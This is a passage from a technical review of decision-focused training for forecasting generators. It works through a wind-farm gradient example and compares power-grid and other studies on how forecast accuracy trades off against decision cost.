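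## Experiments that train generators on the decision itself

The studies so far mostly compared finished models, which differ in many ways. Decision-focused training, which trains a generator to reduce the loss from decisions made with its output, allows a more direct test. The model and data stay fixed, and only the training objective changes. If prediction error and usefulness differ, a generator trained this way should lead to better decisions than the same generator trained to reduce prediction error, even if its error is higher. If the decisions don't improve, prediction error was already a good enough guide for that model and task.

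### One training step

Suppose a wind farm operator promises to deliver a share a of the farm's capacity. The promise earns a, but if a storm shuts the turbines down, the operator pays a penalty of 5a². If p is the probability of a shutdown, the expected cost is −a + 5pa². Each training step has four parts:

1. The model makes a forecast, say p = 20%.
2. A solver finds the cheapest promise under that forecast, which is a = 1/(10p) = 0.5.
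3. The trainer measures what the promise really costs. If the true chance of a shutdown is 25%, the average cost is −0.5 + 5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.1875, a profit.
4. The trainer works out how a small change in each of the model's parameters, θ, would change this cost C, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

The last part uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dC}{d\theta}=\frac{dC}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

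In the example, dC/da is 0.25, so a larger promise would cost more. The expected cost under the forecast has a slope of zero at the best promise, so −1 + 10pa = 0. This must stay true when p changes, so da/dp = −a/p = −2.5. Multiplying the two derivatives gives dC/dp = −0.625, so training should raise the forecast probability. Raising it to 21% lowers the promise to 0.476 and increases the average profit from 0.188 to 0.193. The last factor, dp/dθ, is the same as in ordinary training.

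### When the action jumps

The middle factor causes most of the difficulty. In the example, any forecast of 10% or less leads the operator to promise the full capacity. Raising the forecast from 5% to 6% doesn't change the promise, so the gradient is zero. The decision cost therefore doesn't correct the worst forecasts, even though the operator loses 0.25 on average if the true chance is 25%.

Yes-or-no decisions are even harder to train on. A planner who rents a tent when the chance of rain exceeds 10% does the same thing at 9.7% as at 9.8%, so the gradient of the decision with respect to the forecast is zero everywhere except at 10%, where it is undefined. Many scheduling problems behave this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in their review, *Decision-Focused Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that the solution to a linear program always lies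 at a corner of the set of allowed schedules. As the forecast changes gradually, the solution stays at one corner and then jumps to another.

They group the remedies into four kinds. If the problem is smooth enough, researchers can differentiate the conditions that define the best action, as in the wind example. Otherwise, they can add a term that makes the solution change gradually, average the decision over random changes to the forecast, or replace the decision cost with a similar function that has a useful slope.

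Averaging over random changes to the forecast would work for the tent planner. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20%, so that renting costs 1 and not renting costs 2 on average. If the trainer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to a forecast of 9.8%, the planner rents 46% of the time and the average cost is 1.54. At 9.9%, the planner rents 48% of the time and the average cost is 1.52. The average cost falls smoothly as the forecast improves, but the trainer is minimizing a slightly different cost from the one the planner pays.

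### Lower cost with higher error

Most of the power-system studies that Li and colleagues review train a model to give a single forecast, and several found that costs fell while forecast error rose. Wang et al. (2017) lowered day-ahead costs by 11.33% while error rose by 1.9%. Han et al. (2021) lowered costs by 0.24% and 0.27% on two networks, while error rose by 0.36% and 0.16%. But Muñoz et al. (2020) made wind forecasts 8.53% more accurate and also lowered balancing costs by 2.13%.

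*Diffusion-DFL* (2025) extends the method to a diffusion model. One of its tasks is to schedule a power grid's generation for the next 24 hours, with different penalties for shortage and excess and a limit on how fast output can change. The researchers trained three kinds of model on prediction error, and then on cost.

| Model | RMSE, trained on error | Cost, trained on error | RMSE, trained on cost | Cost, trained on cost |
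|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.120 | 41.2 | 4.997 | 4.32 |
| Normal distribution | 0.117 | 5.58 | 4.525 | 3.72 |
| Diffusion | 0.147 | 7.90 | 3.141 | 3.15 |

Training on cost made all three models far less accurate but much more useful. RMSE was also a poor guide to cost when comparing different kinds of models. In the first two rows, the single forecast was almost as accurate as the normal distribution but led to seven times the cost, probably because a schedule built on one forecast has no margin against a shortage. Among the models trained on cost, however, those with lower error also led to lower costs.

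The size of the increase in error is hard to interpret. With a single forecast, the lowest-cost schedule is the forecast itself, unless the limit on output changes rules it out. The cost includes half the squared gap between schedule and demand, so an RMSE of 5 should give a cost of at least 12.5 per hour, not 4.32. Either the limit kept schedules closer to real demand when forecasts were wild, or the two columns use different units.

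In a stock-picking task, training the diffusion model on decision cost lowered its RMSE from 0.455 to 0.063 and raised the average return from 0.13% to 4.17%. The task uses next-day returns, and 4.17% a day would multiply an investment about 30,000 times in a year of trading. A mistake in the setup or a different unit is more likely than skill to explain that figure, so this result is weak evidence that fidelity and decision quality improve together.

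### A loss that keeps both goals

A generator trained only on cost has no reason to be right about outcomes that don't affect the decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, therefore combine the two goals:

$$\text{Loss}=(1-w)\,\text{ES}(F,y)+w\,c(a^*(F),y)$$

F is the forecast, y is the outcome, and ES is the energy score, which extends CRPS to forecasts of several numbers. They forecast only one number in each task, so ES equals CRPS. The second term is the loss from the action the forecast leads to. They first rescale both terms to a similar size, so the weight w is roughly the share of training devoted to the decision.

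For any w below 1, only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, because the energy score is strictly proper and the decision cost is proper. A model with unlimited data and capacity would therefore learn the same forecast at every such weight. The weight matters only for imperfect models, because it determines where they make their errors.

Their wind-power task resembles the example above. The model forecasts the wind at a Norwegian offshore farm six hours ahead, and the operator chooses how much power to promise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for a shortfall is λ times its square, with λ set to 3, 5 or 10. Turbines shut down in very strong winds, so missing a storm brings the largest penalty. Raeth and Ludwig tested two small networks, a diffusion model that produces a set of samples at each denoising step and an implicit model that turns random noise into a forecast in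 one pass.

| Result as w increased | Diffusion model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Better for λ of 3 and 5, but worse at high w for λ = 10 | Worse for every λ |
| Decision calibration | Better once w exceeded 0.5 | Better |
| Total decision cost | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Cost in very strong winds | Lower, by 11% at λ = 5 and w = 0.9 | Consistently lower only for λ = 10 |

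The trade-off is clearer in the implicit model, whose energy score worsened while its calibration, the match between expected and actual costs, improved. But neither model noticeably lowered the operator's total cost, the most important result for judging whether error and usefulness differ.

The gains in strong winds are less impressive than they look. Only 105 of the 1,409 forecasts in the 2021 test data preceded such winds, and scoring a model only on those cases rewards it for predicting strong winds more often, whether or not it can tell when they are coming. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Raeth and Ludwig did find that at λ = 10 the implicit model exaggerated wind speeds to hedge against the penalty. The total includes the cost of false alarms on other days.

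The calibration gains are also uncertain, because the measure can reward overconfidence, as it could in the replay of frost forecasts. In a frost task for Berlin, some of the implicit model's forecasts became too narrow around freezing when w exceeded 0.5. Calibration improved by about 15% at the best settings, but total cost was mostly flat and the energy score worsened.

An artificial task shows when the method helps. Its outcomes fall into two clusters, and the costly cluster should contain 40% of them. With 1,600 training examples, a diffusion model trained only on the energy score gave that cluster too little weight. Adding the decision cost corrected this and slightly improved both the energy score and the decision cost. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and the improvements in cost and calibration disappeared by 12,800 examples. With w = 1, the model's forecasts still led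 to good actions, but they collapsed to extreme values.

### Weights and three-part losses

*Decision-Weighted Flow Matching for Contextual Stochastic Optimization* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids differentiating through a solver, which is slow. Its generator learns to move random noise towards real examples, and each example is weighted so that the generator learns most from the outcomes that matter to the decision. The weight is 1 plus a multiple of the squared rate at which the loss from a reference decision changes around that outcome. The method lowered regret compared with ordinary training in portfolio and traffic tasks where the aim was to limit the worst losses.

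The weights distort the distribution the generator learns. If a costly outcome has a true chance of 10% and three times the weight of the others, a perfectly trained generator produces it 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of the time. Xie and colleagues account for this distortion in their bound on regret. Under Raeth and Ludwig's loss, a perfect model would still forecast 10%.

In *Diff2SP*, Sun and Liu (2026) train a diffusion model on three losses: its error in predicting the noise, its error in reconstructing the original data, and a decision loss. They report improvements in both fidelity and decisions on artificial and power-system data. Their main comparison is with a GAN, so part of the improvement may come from using a diffusion model rather than from the decision loss. The decision loss compares the lowest achievable cost under a generated scenario with that under the real one. It therefore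 wouldn't distinguish a shortage in the north from an equal shortage in the south if both had the same lowest cost, even if they required different power plants to run.

### Scheduling a power grid

*Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of generator on one problem. A grid operator schedules power plants and buys reserve capacity a day ahead, then corrects the schedule when real demand is known. The network is a standard test system with 11 places where demand is uncertain. The generators were trained on demand in southern China in 2022 and tested on 2023.

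The operator plans for the worst distribution within a set distance of the generated scenarios, to guard against errors in the generator. The researchers trained each generator for accuracy and then adjusted it to lower the operating cost. They also trained a selector that picks a few useful scenarios from a larger set, because the solver slows down as scenarios are added. Costs are in dollars, and the last column shows the average over three versions of the selector.

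| Generator | Separate model for each place, trained for accuracy | One joint model, trained for accuracy | Joint model, trained on cost | Joint model, trained on cost, with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 374,706 | 355,685 | 351,629 | 349,500 |
| GAN | 372,536 | 354,610 | 354,190 | 352,121 |
| Diffusion | 367,380 | 360,903 | 357,833 | 354,622 |

With perfect forecasts the cost would be 311,305. Using a single forecast with a fixed reserve cost at least 398,894.

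Zhou and colleagues report savings of 0.80% to 2.02% of the cost under perfect forecasts, with the selector included. Training the generator on cost, without the selector, lowered the joint models' costs by 1.1% for the VAE, 0.1% for the GAN and 0.9% for the diffusion model. The results come from one network and one test year and have no error bars, so the GAN's saving could be noise.

Modelling all the places together saved 5.1% with the VAE, 4.8% with the GAN and 1.8% with the diffusion model, more than training on cost did. The separate and joint models had nearly the same MAE, RMSE and pinball loss, because those metrics score each place on its own. Much of the mismatch between error and cost here therefore came from metrics that ignored how demand in different places moves together. A metric that scored all the places at once might have favoured the joint models. Zhou and colleagues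 don't report the models' errors after training on cost, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell.

### Should the decision replace general scores?

Training or judging a generator on one decision requires a cost function for that decision, which may be wrong or may change. In the tent example, model B was perfect at one tent price and the worst of the three models at another. Companies may also keep their costs private, which prevents developers from training on them.

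One forecast often serves many users. Li and colleagues point out that grid operators use the same demand forecast to schedule power plants, clear markets, manage batteries and adjust customers' demand. Building a separate model for each use would take a lot of work, and Raeth and Ludwig acknowledge that their method needs one for every decision-maker. Some inputs can't be trained this way at all. For example, a wind-power model may depend on a physics-based weather forecast, which has no parameters that can be trained on the cost of a decision.

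A model tuned to one decision can also mislead people making other decisions. Li and colleagues give an example in which an operator must buy a fixed amount of reserve power whatever the forecast. A forecast 3% below real demand then costs the operator less than a perfect one, because the operator uses the reserve already paid for. That forecast is useful for this purchase, but it would give a household deciding when to charge a car a deliberately low estimate of demand.

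Tests on the task are also slow and noisy. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one training example with 200 scenarios would take about 25 seconds to solve and 397 seconds to differentiate. *Diffusion-DFL* needed about 60 gigabytes of memory to differentiate through the whole sampling process, although an approximation needed only 0.13 gigabytes and gave similar results. Costs often depend on a few rare events, so a general score that uses every observation can be a steadier guide, as the broad pinball loss was for choosing battery-trading models.

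Those who favour judging generators by regret can reply that no general score is neutral, since every proper score is an average over some population of users, and choosing CRPS means accepting the population its formula implies. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, call regret often the most informative criterion and consider likelihood and sample quality "at best secondary". They accept that exact regret is rarely observable, and suggest estimating it from held-out periods, shared stress scenarios or controlled changes to the data.

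One of their examples shows the limits of this position. They trained a generator on power outages in ten counties around Atlanta to help utilities plan crews and equipment. They had no specific planning problem to test it on, so they compared the generated and real outages using MMD, the distribution within each county and the correlations between counties. Developers who release a generator for general use also lack a specific problem to test it on.

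Reporting both the energy score and the decision cost is a reasonable compromise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest training with a few values of the decision weight w, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and measuring both scores for each version on held-out data. The user then chooses the version with the lowest decision cost among those whose energy score is still acceptable. Rare disasters need a larger weight than common events because few training examples contain them. Someone with different costs can check how much the tuning reduced general accuracy, and use the version trained with w = 0 if the reduction is too large.
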